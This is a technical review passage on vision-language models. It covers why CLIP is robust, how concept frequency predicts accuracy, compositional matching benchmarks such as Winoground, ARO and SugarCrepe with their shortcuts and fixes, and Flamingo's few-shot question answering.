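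The next experiment kept varied images but removed most of the language. It used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. Fang and colleagues started with an image encoder trained on the pictures alone to match altered versions of the same picture. They then trained it further as a classifier on 1.7 million images, labelling each one by searching its caption for the name of an ImageNet category.

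| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then labels found by word search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier, which used no language model, was nearly as accurate as CLIP and had similar effective robustness. Different prompts and other contrastive losses did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images alone, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause. Captions help indirectly, since they let developers use varied images without paying people to label them.

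These models were small by CLIP's standards. The best one trained on ImageNet-Captions with the original text reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so language might still contribute something when a model trains on 400 million pairs, as CLIP did. But *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) supports the main finding. It reports that ordinary classifiers with labels taken from captions can be even more robust than vision-language models trained on the same data.

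Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity* that training CLIP models on images from more sources can make them less robust. They trained models on six web sources, with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each. No source was best for every kind of distribution shift. Stock photographs from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions.

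A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone, so mixing the sources did not combine their strengths. Training on all 30 million pairs also gave an in-between result. The researchers proved that this must happen in a simplified case with two categories and a linear classifier, where training on a mixture produces a weighted average of the classifiers that each source would produce alone. The robustness of that average lies between theirs.

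Adding a weaker data source can dilute the robustness of a better one, although the extra data can still raise accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested this only on datasets far smaller than CLIP's, but they give reasons to expect the same pattern at full scale.

### The price of rare concepts

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) made the vague explanation of "variety" more precise by counting how often each concept in a test appeared in the training data. They compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 tasks: 17 in classification, two in image-text retrieval and eight in generating images from text. Most concepts were objects, but some were scenes or actions, such as brushing teeth. They studied 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, along with the five public datasets used to train them, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs.

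The study counted an image-caption pair toward a concept only if the concept appeared in both the picture and the caption. It searched the captions for the concept's words, after reducing each word to its dictionary form, and used an image-tagging model called RAM++ to check which concepts each picture showed. Checking both matters because captions often don't describe their pictures. In 5.3% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36.5% of YFCC-15M's, the picture and the caption had none of the concepts in common.

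Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the count, a relation known as log-linear:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pairs with the concept)

Here b is the number of points gained each time the count grows tenfold. Suppose, to use invented figures, that b is 10 and that a concept with 1,000 training pairs has an accuracy of 40%:

| Training pairs with the concept | Accuracy | Extra pairs needed for the last 10 points |
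|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | – |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

In this example, each gain of 10 points requires ten times as much data as the one before. In general, a gain of g points multiplies the required data by 10^(g/b), where b is the gain from a tenfold increase in data. A single point therefore takes about 26% more pairs here, which is about 260 more for a concept with 1,000 pairs and about 260,000 more for one with a million. The phrase "exponential data" in the title refers to this growth.

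The same pattern appeared in classification, retrieval and image generation, across different prompts and model sizes. Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models did better on common concepts only because the training data contained images closely resembling the test images. They removed the 50 million most similar images from a set of 200 million and retrained. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear relation remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts.

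More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Collecting data from another part of the web may not help much, because the same concepts tend to be rare there too. The correlations between the concept counts of four of the datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97.

To test rare concepts directly, the researchers collected 130,000 images of 290 of the least frequent ones, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on this set, called "Let It Wag!", than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap narrowed among larger models, where each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

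Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's results do not amount to "zero-shot" generalisation. This is partly a matter of definition, since they reserve the term for unseen concepts. But their finding also implies that a high average score does not guarantee accuracy on an unusual photograph.

The plots average many concepts of similar frequency, so they show little about how well frequency predicts accuracy on any single concept. Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake, for example, is hard to tell from other small brown snakes however many pictures a model was trained on. Showing that rarity itself lowers accuracy requires varying how often a concept appears in the training data.

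*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that trains a model more often on the rare concepts in LAION-400M. After seeing half as many samples, the model was more accurate on rare ImageNet categories than one trained with RECLIP, a version of CLIP training that uses less compute. It was almost as accurate on common categories. Rarity therefore seems to lower accuracy, but developers can offset some of the effect by reusing the rare examples they have.

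### How CLIP copes with unbalanced data

CLIP also handles the imbalance better than classifiers trained on category labels. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet category depended less than the classifiers' did on how common the category was in training. The link weakened further as the dataset grew.

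Part of the reason is how CLIP trains. An ordinary classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 categories at every step, so rare categories always compete with common ones. CLIP compares a picture only with the texts in the current batch. In a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions, only about 600 of the categories appear, so a rare category often doesn't have to compete with some of the most common ones.

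Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by giving an ordinary classifier a random subset of the categories at each training step. Its bias towards common categories fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. More descriptive captions and more data reduced CLIP's bias further.

This is consistent with the log-linear relation, because CLIP's accuracy can depend less on frequency than other models' accuracy does and still depend on it a good deal. Wen and colleagues also studied ImageNet's categories, while "Let It Wag!" was built from the rarest concepts.

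More data may not help much with concepts that people seldom write down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions, while only 0.2% of the data relates to reasoning about time. Colours are also easier to learn because they look similar from one object to the next. Learning to recognise black shoes helps a model recognise black horses, but a scene described as "before a game" looks nothing like one described as "before an exam".

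Outsiders cannot count the training data of recent commercial models, so it is harder to check whether frequency still matters for them. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses the frequency of emotion words in Google Books as a substitute, and reports that the 2025 models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do better on emotions with more common names. This is only suggestive, because word counts in books are a rough guide to training images and there are few emotion categories to compare.

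### Familiar objects in new combinations

No dataset can contain every combination of objects, so a useful model has to recognise familiar objects in new combinations. Two studies from 2025 tested whether CLIP can do this and came to different conclusions.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched Flickr30K and COCO for test items whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. CLIP models did about as well on these new combinations as on known ones when finding images by caption, and slightly worse when finding captions by image.

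The researchers could predict CLIP's success from how often each object appeared in the training data. They combined these counts using the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their counts. One rare object lowers this mean sharply. If one object appears a million times and the other 100 times, the mean is only 10,000. The researchers concluded that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them.

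The definition of a new combination is loose, though. A caption naming a woman, a dog, a stick and a raincoat would count as new even if the training data contained thousands of pictures with any three of them. The test also counts a search as successful if a correct match appears in the top ten results. A system could often achieve this by looking for each object separately, without identifying who is throwing the stick.

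Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, looked at how unusual a pair is, not just whether it is new. They used a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log( share of captions with both words / (share with the first × share with the second) )

Suppose "dog" occurs in 1 caption in 100 and "umbrella" in 1 in 1,000. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in 1 caption in 100,000. If they actually occur together in 1 in 10,000, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 10 and the PMI is positive. At 1 in a million, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is negative. Because the ratio accounts for how often each word occurs separately, a pair doesn't get a low PMI just because its words are rare.

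Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and asked a CLIP model to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The largest of four models still had a gap of 13.4 points. When they pasted a small picture of an unrelated object into real ImageNet photographs, the gap was 10 points. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs cut that gap to 1 point, but did little for the generated images.

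Some of the gap may arise because objects that often appear together make each other easier to recognize, rather than because unusual pairings make recognition harder. For example, a saddle is a good clue that a blurry animal is a horse. The image generator may also draw unusual pairs less well, although that would not explain the result with pasted pictures.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Two rare objects can be missing as a pair from the training data by chance, even if they aren't an unlikely pair, so many of Wiedemer and colleagues' new combinations may not have had a low PMI. CLIP can apparently recognise familiar objects in new combinations, but less reliably when the combination is unlikely.

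The pattern also appears in models that answer questions. Qu and Xie tested LLaVA, an open vision-language model that uses CLIP's image encoder, on VQAv2. On questions that need more than a yes or no, accuracy was 15 points lower when the words of the question and answer rarely occur together than when they often do. They attribute this to the image encoder, but a language prior could produce the same result, because an answer that often occurs with the question's words is easier to guess without using the image.

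LLaVA was also more likely to answer "yes" when the things named in the question often occur together. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. But they report the pattern for questions whose correct answer was "yes", so LLaVA may instead have been better at recognising familiar pairs.

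## Captions with the same words in a different order

Compositional matching depends on how a caption's words combine, such as who throws a stick for whom, as well as on which words occur. The best-known test is *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), on which CLIP's overall score was below chance. Later work has found faults in most such tests, including Winoground, but CLIP's weakness at compositional matching is real.

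### Two pictures and two captions

Winoground has 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions. The captions use the same words (or, in a few items, the same parts of words) in a different order, and each fits only one of the photographs. One item has the captions "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model that treats a caption as a "bag of words", ignoring word order, gives both captions the same score for a given photograph, so it cannot match them to the right photographs.

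The model scores all four combinations of picture and caption. Suppose one item produces these cosines:

| | Caption 1: "A dog chases a woman" | Caption 2: "A woman chases a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1: the dog is chasing | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Picture 2: the woman is chasing | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Let s(i, j) be the score of picture i with caption j. The model can earn three points on the item:

text score: s(1, 1) > s(1, 2) and s(2, 2) > s(2, 1)

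image score: s(1, 1) > s(2, 1) and s(2, 2) > s(1, 2)

group score: all four of these comparisons are right

The text score compares the numbers in each row. Picture 1 scores 0.31 with caption 1 and 0.30 with caption 2, while picture 2 scores 0.29 with caption 2 and 0.28 with caption 1. Both pictures score higher with the right caption, so the model gets the point. The image score compares the numbers in each column. Caption 1 scores higher with the right picture, but caption 2 scores 0.30 with the wrong picture and only 0.29 with the right one, so the model gets no point for the image score or the group score.

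The chance levels assume that the four numbers in the table are random and independent. The text score requires two comparisons to come out right. They involve different numbers, so the probability is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%, and the same is true of the image score. The group score requires both correct pairs to outscore both wrong pairs. Its four comparisons share numbers, so their probabilities can't be multiplied. Instead, there are six equally likely choices for the top two of the four numbers, and only one is right, so the probability is 1/6, or 16.7%.

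| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |
| Chance | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |

None of the other models that Thrush and colleagues tested reached chance on the group score, and the best got 14.50%. A model can fall below chance because its four numbers aren't independent. If it rates one picture higher whatever the caption, it gets an image score of zero. CLIP did this on items whose two photographs came from the same series and so looked much alike.

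CLIP's text score was far higher, at 80.8%, on 26 items that include pairs such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". People scored 76.9% on these items. The swap turns a verb into a noun and the captions describe different things, so recognising single words helps a lot in matching them to images.

The human scores are probably too low. The crowd workers saw one picture and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. For "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them", all ten workers accepted both pictures, although the experts who wrote the item preferred one. Seeing the whole item would have made the intended pairing clearer.

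Winoground also tests more than word order. Diwan, Berry and colleagues argued in *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) that some items need common sense or knowledge of the world. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites a count in which 19.5% of items require complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. Winoground has only 400 items, and fewer that test word order alone, so it is hard to tell which kinds of word order a model gets wrong.

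### Why search tests miss the problem

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger test, called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. Most pair a photograph with a true caption and a false one made by swapping two words. For example, the model has to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", or decide whether a picture shows a crouched cat and an open door or an open cat and a crouched door.

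CLIP scored 62% on attributes and about 60% on relations, where guessing would score 50%. In a third part of the test, the model had to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions of it, where guessing would score 20%. CLIP scored 46% with captions from COCO and 59% with captions from Flickr30K.

These are poor results for a model that does well at image-text retrieval. To find out how much retrieval depends on word order, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in the test sets and ran the searches again:

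| Share of COCO images with a correct caption ranked first | Normal captions | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (a small version) | 50.3% | 34.1% |
| BLIP, another model from 2022 | 81.4% | 69.0% |

They call such losses marginal, which understates CLIP's loss of about a third of its correct matches. Some of that loss may have come from shuffled text being unusual rather than from the missing word order. Still, random ranking would score about 0.02%, so CLIP could make most of its correct matches from the words alone.

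A model can do well on a retrieval test without using word order, because the wrong captions usually name different things. If one photograph out of 5,000 shows a horse eating grass, nearly all the competing captions are about other subjects, such as kitchens, buses and tennis players. The model would need word order only to reject a caption like "grass eating a horse", which people don't write. CLIP's training rarely requires word order either, because it also compares each picture mostly with unrelated texts.

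Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, making the alternatives difficult by adding a word-swapped false caption for every true one and putting similar pictures in the same batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, improved on CLIP's scores from 63% to 81% on relations, from 62% to 71% on attributes, and from 46% to 86% on scrambled COCO captions. It showed no substantial loss on ordinary classification and retrieval.

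### False captions that sound false

Nobody needs a photograph to reject "the grass is eating the horse". A model could score well on ARO by learning which captions are plausible, and NegCLIP's results on individual relations look a lot like that:

| Relation | Cases | CLIP | Fine-tuned on COCO, no swapped captions | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 949 | 47% | 88% | 99% |
| on | 1,684 | 52% | 58% | 86% |
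| to the left of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| behind | 574 | 56% | 34% | 29% |

Shirts don't wear people, so a model can pick the right caption for "wearing" from the text alone. "To the left of" is equally plausible in either order, and NegCLIP scores at chance on it. On "behind" it fell below chance, as one would expect if it had learned which things captions usually place behind others and applied that pattern to every picture. The table doesn't prove this explanation, but its results are hard to reconcile with a general understanding of relations.

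*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the shortcut directly with two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. Each model picked the caption it rated higher. The better of the two beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks drawn from ARO and two similar tests.

SugarCrepe, a replacement benchmark, has 7,512 items, each with one true and one false caption. ChatGPT wrote the false captions, with instructions to keep them grammatical and sensible. For the caption "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches", an older program had produced "Group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches", whereas ChatGPT wrote "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches". The researchers then checked by hand that each false caption really was false for its picture.

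In the last step they balanced the set. For each item they calculated how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the true caption was than the false one. If, for example, the true caption led by a certain margin in 800 items and trailed by the same margin in 200, they kept only 200 of each. Choosing the more plausible caption is then right half the time, and both blind models fell to about 50%.

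NegCLIP's advantage shrank too. The table shows accuracy on false captions made by swapping words. For a fair comparison, the older kind of false captions were rebuilt from COCO captions.

| | Older swapped captions | SugarCrepe's swapped captions |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.6% | 63.3% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| NegCLIP | 94.4% | 75.3% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% |

Training with swapped captions had seemed to add 25.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but it added only 4.5 on SugarCrepe. CLIP models did nearly as well as people when the false caption replaced one object with another, but every model Hsieh and colleagues tested did badly on swaps, regardless of its size or training data.

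SugarCrepe only partly fixed the problem. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model and tested it on SugarCrepe without the pictures. It averaged 82.4%, against 72.9% for CLIP with the pictures. This is partly because of caption length. Some false captions add an object to the true one, and every extra word makes a sentence less probable, so a language model that picked the more probable sentence got more than 90% of these items right. But even without pictures, the captioning model also beat CLIP on swapped objects, by 74.4% to 61.4%, where length gives little help. CLIP was ahead only when the false caption replaced an object, by 90.9% to 71.6%, or an attribute, by 80.0% to 74.0%.

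SugarCrepe's balancing removed only the clues that its two filter models could detect, and other models found different ones. Even two text-only models from the same family as the grammar filter averaged about 68%, while the filter itself scored 52.7%. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that filtering can't solve this and recommend group scores like Winoground's. Those scores block the shortcut because, as with VQAv2's paired pictures, a model that ignores the pictures must get one picture in each pair wrong, so its text score is zero on every item.

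### Missing information or a poor comparison?

CLIP could fail to distinguish who does what for two reasons. Its encoders may not record this information, or the image and text encoders may record it in forms that don't align under cosine similarity. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tried to distinguish between these explanations for one simple ability, matching colours and other attributes to the right objects.

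One study tested CLIP on computer-made scenes with two objects, such as an orange cube and a blue cylinder. When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it scored between 50% and 56% on three datasets, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings alone to answer questions such as "what colour is the cube?". It was right 95–99% of the time on colour-shape combinations that were not in its training data. The same experiment on caption embeddings gave 99–100%.

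So both embeddings contain the information about colours, but comparing the embeddings doesn't use it. The evidence is stronger for pictures than for text, as a control test showed. The test used encoders trained to record attributes without tying them to objects. Classifiers fitted to their output should have done badly, but they still scored 66% for pictures and 85% for text.

Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a single matrix with swapped captions and multiplied the text embeddings by it, without changing either encoder. This improved matching on ARO, SugarCrepe and COCO. It also takes little computation, since anyone with a large collection of stored image embeddings can keep using it.

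*Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (Kwon, Min and Sohn, 2025) takes the opposite view, that the text encoder is the main bottleneck because training it to match captions to pictures leads it to encode objects well but relations poorly. The paper's retraining of the text encoder helps, but this doesn't settle the dispute. Like the matrix, retraining can correct a mismatch with the image encoder even if the text encoder already recorded the relations.

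Results may also differ between colours and positions. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) tested three models on pictures of simple shapes: CLIP; ViLT, which processes picture and text together in one network; and an image generator converted into a classifier. After fine-tuning, ViLT and the converted generator could match colours to shapes fairly well. None of the three could reliably tell "cube left sphere" from "cube right sphere" for new pairs of shapes when the options included such reversals. CLIP's embeddings for "left" and "right" were very similar, which suggests that the encoders are at fault, though a classifier can sometimes still detect a small difference between embeddings.

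*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) goes further and argues that no amount of training would be enough. According to its analysis, a system that represents a picture and a text as one vector each and compares the vectors' directions can't correctly represent objects, their attributes, their locations and negation. This is compatible with the matrix's success, because the matrix improved attribute matching without making it perfect and wasn't meant to handle locations or negation.

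### What retraining and new scoring rules gain

Kwon and colleagues' model, READ-CLIP, learns from false captions as NegCLIP does, but its text encoder is trained on two extra tasks. The encoder must produce a caption embedding from which a separate language model can reconstruct a paraphrase of the caption, which is difficult if the embedding holds only a list of objects. It must also give paraphrases similar embeddings, so that it doesn't just memorise the exact wording.

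Across five tests of compositional matching, READ-CLIP averaged 64.1%, compared with 52.0% for the original CLIP and 59.6% for NegCLIP. On SugarCrepe, READ-CLIP scored 87.0% and the original CLIP 73.2%, but READ-CLIP was less than 5 points above the captioning model that never saw the pictures. On What's Up, a test of spatial relations, READ-CLIP scored only 43.9%, compared with 41.0% for the original, and none of the other five retraining methods did better. Models seem to learn a good deal from swapped captions about attributes and what people tend to write, but very little about where things are.

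Another group of methods changes the scoring rule. *Is CLIP ideal?* proposes comparing every word with every image patch and using a small trained model to turn the resulting table into a score. The table records where in the image each word matched, which a single cosine similarity loses.

Word-by-word comparison can make a false caption look well supported. If a picture shows an orange square and a blue triangle, both "blue" and "square" in the caption "a blue square" match patches of the picture. To address this, *Flow-CLIP* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each word's embedding to the picture, measures whether the adjustment makes the word fit the picture better or worse, and adds the average change to the ordinary score.

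Their training also includes a neat guard against plausible-sounding captions. Let the margin be

margin(picture) = score(picture, true caption) − score(picture, false caption)

Training pushes the score margin between the true and scrambled captions to be larger with the right picture than with an unrelated one. If a model prefers the true caption only because it sounds more natural, the margin is the same with every picture, so this preference doesn't help it meet the training objective. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, applying a matrix to the text embeddings was enough to produce much of the improvement on scrambled captions. The word-by-word part further improved how well the model matched attributes to objects, but introduced some new mistakes about positions.

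### Generative models and a dispute over the metric

Models that generate text have done much better on Winoground than CLIP. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) report in *Test-Time Matching* that the previous best group score was 58.75%, which other researchers had reached with GPT-4V and elaborate prompting. In their own test, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, scored 69.75%, still well below the human score of 85.50%. They chose GPT-4.1 over GPT-5 because it provides the probabilities of its answers, which they needed to calculate matching scores. Both model scores are old and probably understate what current models can do.

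Zhu and colleagues' main complaint is about the group score itself, which they consider too strict. In the example with the dog and the woman, the model failed because it liked picture 1 slightly too much. Yet it could still have paired everything correctly. There are only two ways to assign two captions to two pictures, and the model could compare their totals:

correct assignment: 0.31 + 0.29 = 0.60

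wrong assignment: 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58

Their alternative, the group matching score, counts an item as solved if the correct pairing of pictures and captions has a higher total score than the swapped pairing. A general preference for one picture or one caption adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels out. By this rule, GPT-4.1 solves 91.38% of the items, and SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, rises from 10.25% to 67%.

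These jumps look larger than they are, because chance rises as well, from 1/6 to 1/2. One way to correct for that is to ask how far a score has moved from chance towards perfection:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (100% − chance)

| | Group score | Adjusted | Group matching score | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 10.25% | −8% | 67% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 64% | 91.38% | 83% |
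| People | 85.50% | 83% | – | – |

SigLIP still gains a lot, so the old metric did miss some sensitivity to word order. That fits the finding that CLIP's embeddings hold more information than its raw cosines capture. The claim that GPT-4.1 has overtaken people is less well supported, because it compares GPT-4.1's score under the lenient rule with people's score under the strict one. Any item that passes the strict rule also passes the lenient one, so people's score under the lenient rule must be at least 85.50% and is probably higher. After the adjustment for chance, GPT-4.1 and people are level, even though only GPT-4.1 was scored under the lenient rule.

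The matching rule also assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one of the pictures. Winoground is built that way, but someone checking one caption against one photograph has only one score, with no second pair to cancel out the model's bias toward particular captions or pictures. The stricter group score is closer to that task because it at least requires every correct pair in the item to score higher than every wrong pair.

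Zhu and colleagues also let models train on their own answers, a procedure called test-time matching. A model assigns captions to pictures throughout the test set and keeps the assignments with the widest gap between the two totals, at first about 15–30% of the items. It trains on those as if they were correct, then repeats this with a smaller required gap until it has used more than 90% of the items. Test-time matching raised SigLIP from 67% to 72.5% on Winoground. Accuracy also improved on some tests with a single picture per item, where the two metrics are identical, in one case by 85.7% of its starting value. The procedure doesn't use the test's correct labels, so the result could still be called zero-shot, but by the end the model has trained on most of the test's pictures and captions.

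## Flamingo: answering questions from a few examples

Flamingo, which DeepMind announced in April 2022, writes its own answers to questions, whereas CLIP and its successors can only choose among answers supplied to them. A user can put a few solved examples of a task in the prompt and then ask about a new picture. DeepMind (2022) presented this as a way to avoid labelling thousands of images for each new task, such as counting the zebras in a photograph.

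The examples raised Flamingo's scores, in some cases by a lot, but it is less clear how the model used them. Later experiments on similar models suggest that, in visual question answering, the text of the examples mattered much more than their pictures.

### Connecting pictures to a language model

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) describe three Flamingo models, the largest with 80 billion weights. It joins an image encoder, trained with the same loss as CLIP, to Chinchilla, a text-only language model with 70 billion weights. Both are frozen, so further training changes only the new parts that connect them.

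Flamingo handles a picture and its accompanying text in four steps:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, which are lists of numbers describing its regions.
2. A small network called the Perceiver Resampler reduces the grid to 64 visual tokens. It has 64 learned queries, each of which gathers information from the whole grid, so the output is the same size for any picture or video.
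3. New cross-attention layers, inserted before every seventh layer of Chinchilla, let each piece of text draw information from the visual tokens.
4. Chinchilla's own layers process the result and predict the next token of text.

Adding untrained layers to a working language model would normally disrupt it. Flamingo avoids this with a gate on each new layer:

new text features = old text features + tanh(α) × information from the picture

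The layer learns the number α, which starts at 0. Since tanh(0) is 0, Flamingo begins training with the same output as Chinchilla. If α reaches 0.5, the layer adds about 46% of the information it has gathered.

Each piece of text can draw directly only on the last picture before it. Information from earlier pictures reaches it only through the text in between. This restriction worked better than giving the text direct access to all earlier pictures. It also let the model use 32 pictures in a prompt after training on at most five at a time.

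Much of Flamingo's ability to answer questions comes from its language model. Alayrac and colleagues tested this on their smallest model, with four examples in the prompt. When they trained the language model's weights instead of freezing them, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 55.8% to 47.4%, apparently because the model lost some of what it had learned from text. The first version of *Flamingo* also reports that using a language model trained on a smaller, less carefully filtered text collection lowered VQAv2 accuracy to 47.1% but barely changed accuracy on ImageNet's object categories. Using a much smaller image encoder lowered VQAv2 accuracy by only 3 points.

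Flamingo's strong language model also gives it strong language priors. When asked what was on a phone's screen, it answered "A text message from a friend", which was plausible but wrong. When asked whom a person was texting, it answered "The driver", although the picture could not show who it was.

### Learning from web pages

Flamingo trained on text and pictures from 43 million web pages, kept in their original order. Each example from these pages had 256 tokens and up to five pictures. Flamingo also trained on about 2.1 billion image-text pairs and 27 million short videos with descriptions. For all of this data, the model learned to predict the next token from the preceding text and the latest picture. None of the data had labels made for machine learning, so Flamingo did not train on VQA datasets.

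A web page that alternates photographs with captions resembles a prompt with solved examples. Removing such pages from Flamingo's training data lowered the smallest model's average on five tests from 70.7% to 53.4% of the best published results. Most of the drop was in captioning; accuracy on VQAv2 fell by only about 3 points, from 55.8% to 52.7%.

### A prompt with four examples

For VQA, the prompt contains pictures, each followed by a question and its answer, except that the last answer is missing. The first two questions below come from an illustration by Alayrac and colleagues, and the others are invented.

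| Picture | Text that follows it |
|---|---|
| A cat in sunglasses | Question: What's the cat wearing? Answer: sunglasses |
| Three elephants | Question: How many animals? Answer: 3 |
| A bus at a stop | Question: What colour is the bus? Answer: red |
| An empty kitchen | Question: Is anyone cooking? Answer: no |
| The beach snapshot | Question: What is the woman throwing? Answer: |

Flamingo continues the text after the last "Answer:" until it produces a marker that ends the example. The prompt contains no instruction to use the image or keep the answer short, so the model has to infer both from the pattern of the examples.

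### Scores with 0, 4 and 32 examples

The table shows the largest model's results on three tests. VizWiz contains photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. In Hateful Memes, the model has to decide whether a meme is hateful.

| Test | 0 examples | 4 examples | 32 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (VQA accuracy) | 56.3 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.0 |
| VizWiz (VQA accuracy) | 31.6 | 39.6 | 49.8 | 65.7 |
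| Hateful Memes (ROC AUC) | 46.4 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 86.6 |

Flamingo's 56.3% on VQAv2 is well above the 41.40% of Goyal and colleagues' question-only model, so Flamingo was using the pictures. With 32 examples, it beat the best fine-tuned systems of the time on six of 16 tests. One was OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge and so favour a model built on a large language model.

Going beyond four examples improved results most on VizWiz, perhaps partly because of its answer conventions. Some of its photographs are too blurred or badly aimed to answer the question, and for these the expected answer is "unanswerable". A model is unlikely to produce that word from the question alone, but it can learn it from one example.

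Fine-tuning added another 14 to 17 points on each test. Only part of this gain came from having more labelled examples, because Alayrac and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned model larger images and let training change the image encoder, which probably helps with small details.

The Hateful Memes scores are not percentages of correct answers. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks the memes:

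ROC AUC = probability that a random hateful meme gets a higher score than a random harmless one

Suppose a model gives two hateful memes scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The hateful meme scores higher in three of the four possible hateful-harmless pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.75, or 75 on the scale used in the table. Random scores give 50 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100.

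Flamingo's score of 46.4 without examples is therefore slightly worse than guessing. The two smaller models scored 53.7 and 57.0, so size didn't help. With four examples, the largest model's score rose to 68.6. The examples must have changed which memes it rated as more hateful, not just how often it answered "yes", because shifting every meme's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

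Even so, 70.0 is not much better than the 66.1 that CLIP had already reached with no examples. The first version of *Flamingo* also reports 70.0 with 8 and 16 examples, so adding more had stopped helping. The prompt for this test also included the words written on the meme, so the model did not have to read them from the image.

### How much the model had already seen

Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompts for open-ended questions contained two solved examples from the dataset with their pictures removed. In the table above, this would leave only the text about the cat and the elephants. Alayrac and colleagues found that one text example worked badly because the model's answers became too similar to it, and that using more than two helped only slightly. They found that no text examples were needed for tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as Hateful Memes.

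Flamingo's developers argue that giving the model two question-answer pairs is no more of an advantage than giving it a carefully worded instruction, since developers need labelled examples to find out which wording works. They criticise CLIP's zero-shot results for the same reason. That is a reasonable defence, but two real question-answer pairs show a model how long the answers should be, which can raise its score. Flamingo had this help when it scored 56.3% on VQAv2, the result that BLIP-2's developers later compared with their own zero-shot score.

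With four or 32 examples, the dataset is no longer strictly unseen. The examples come from the same collection as the test questions and share its kinds of pictures, question style and common answers. A user with an unusual task would have to supply examples of similar quality.

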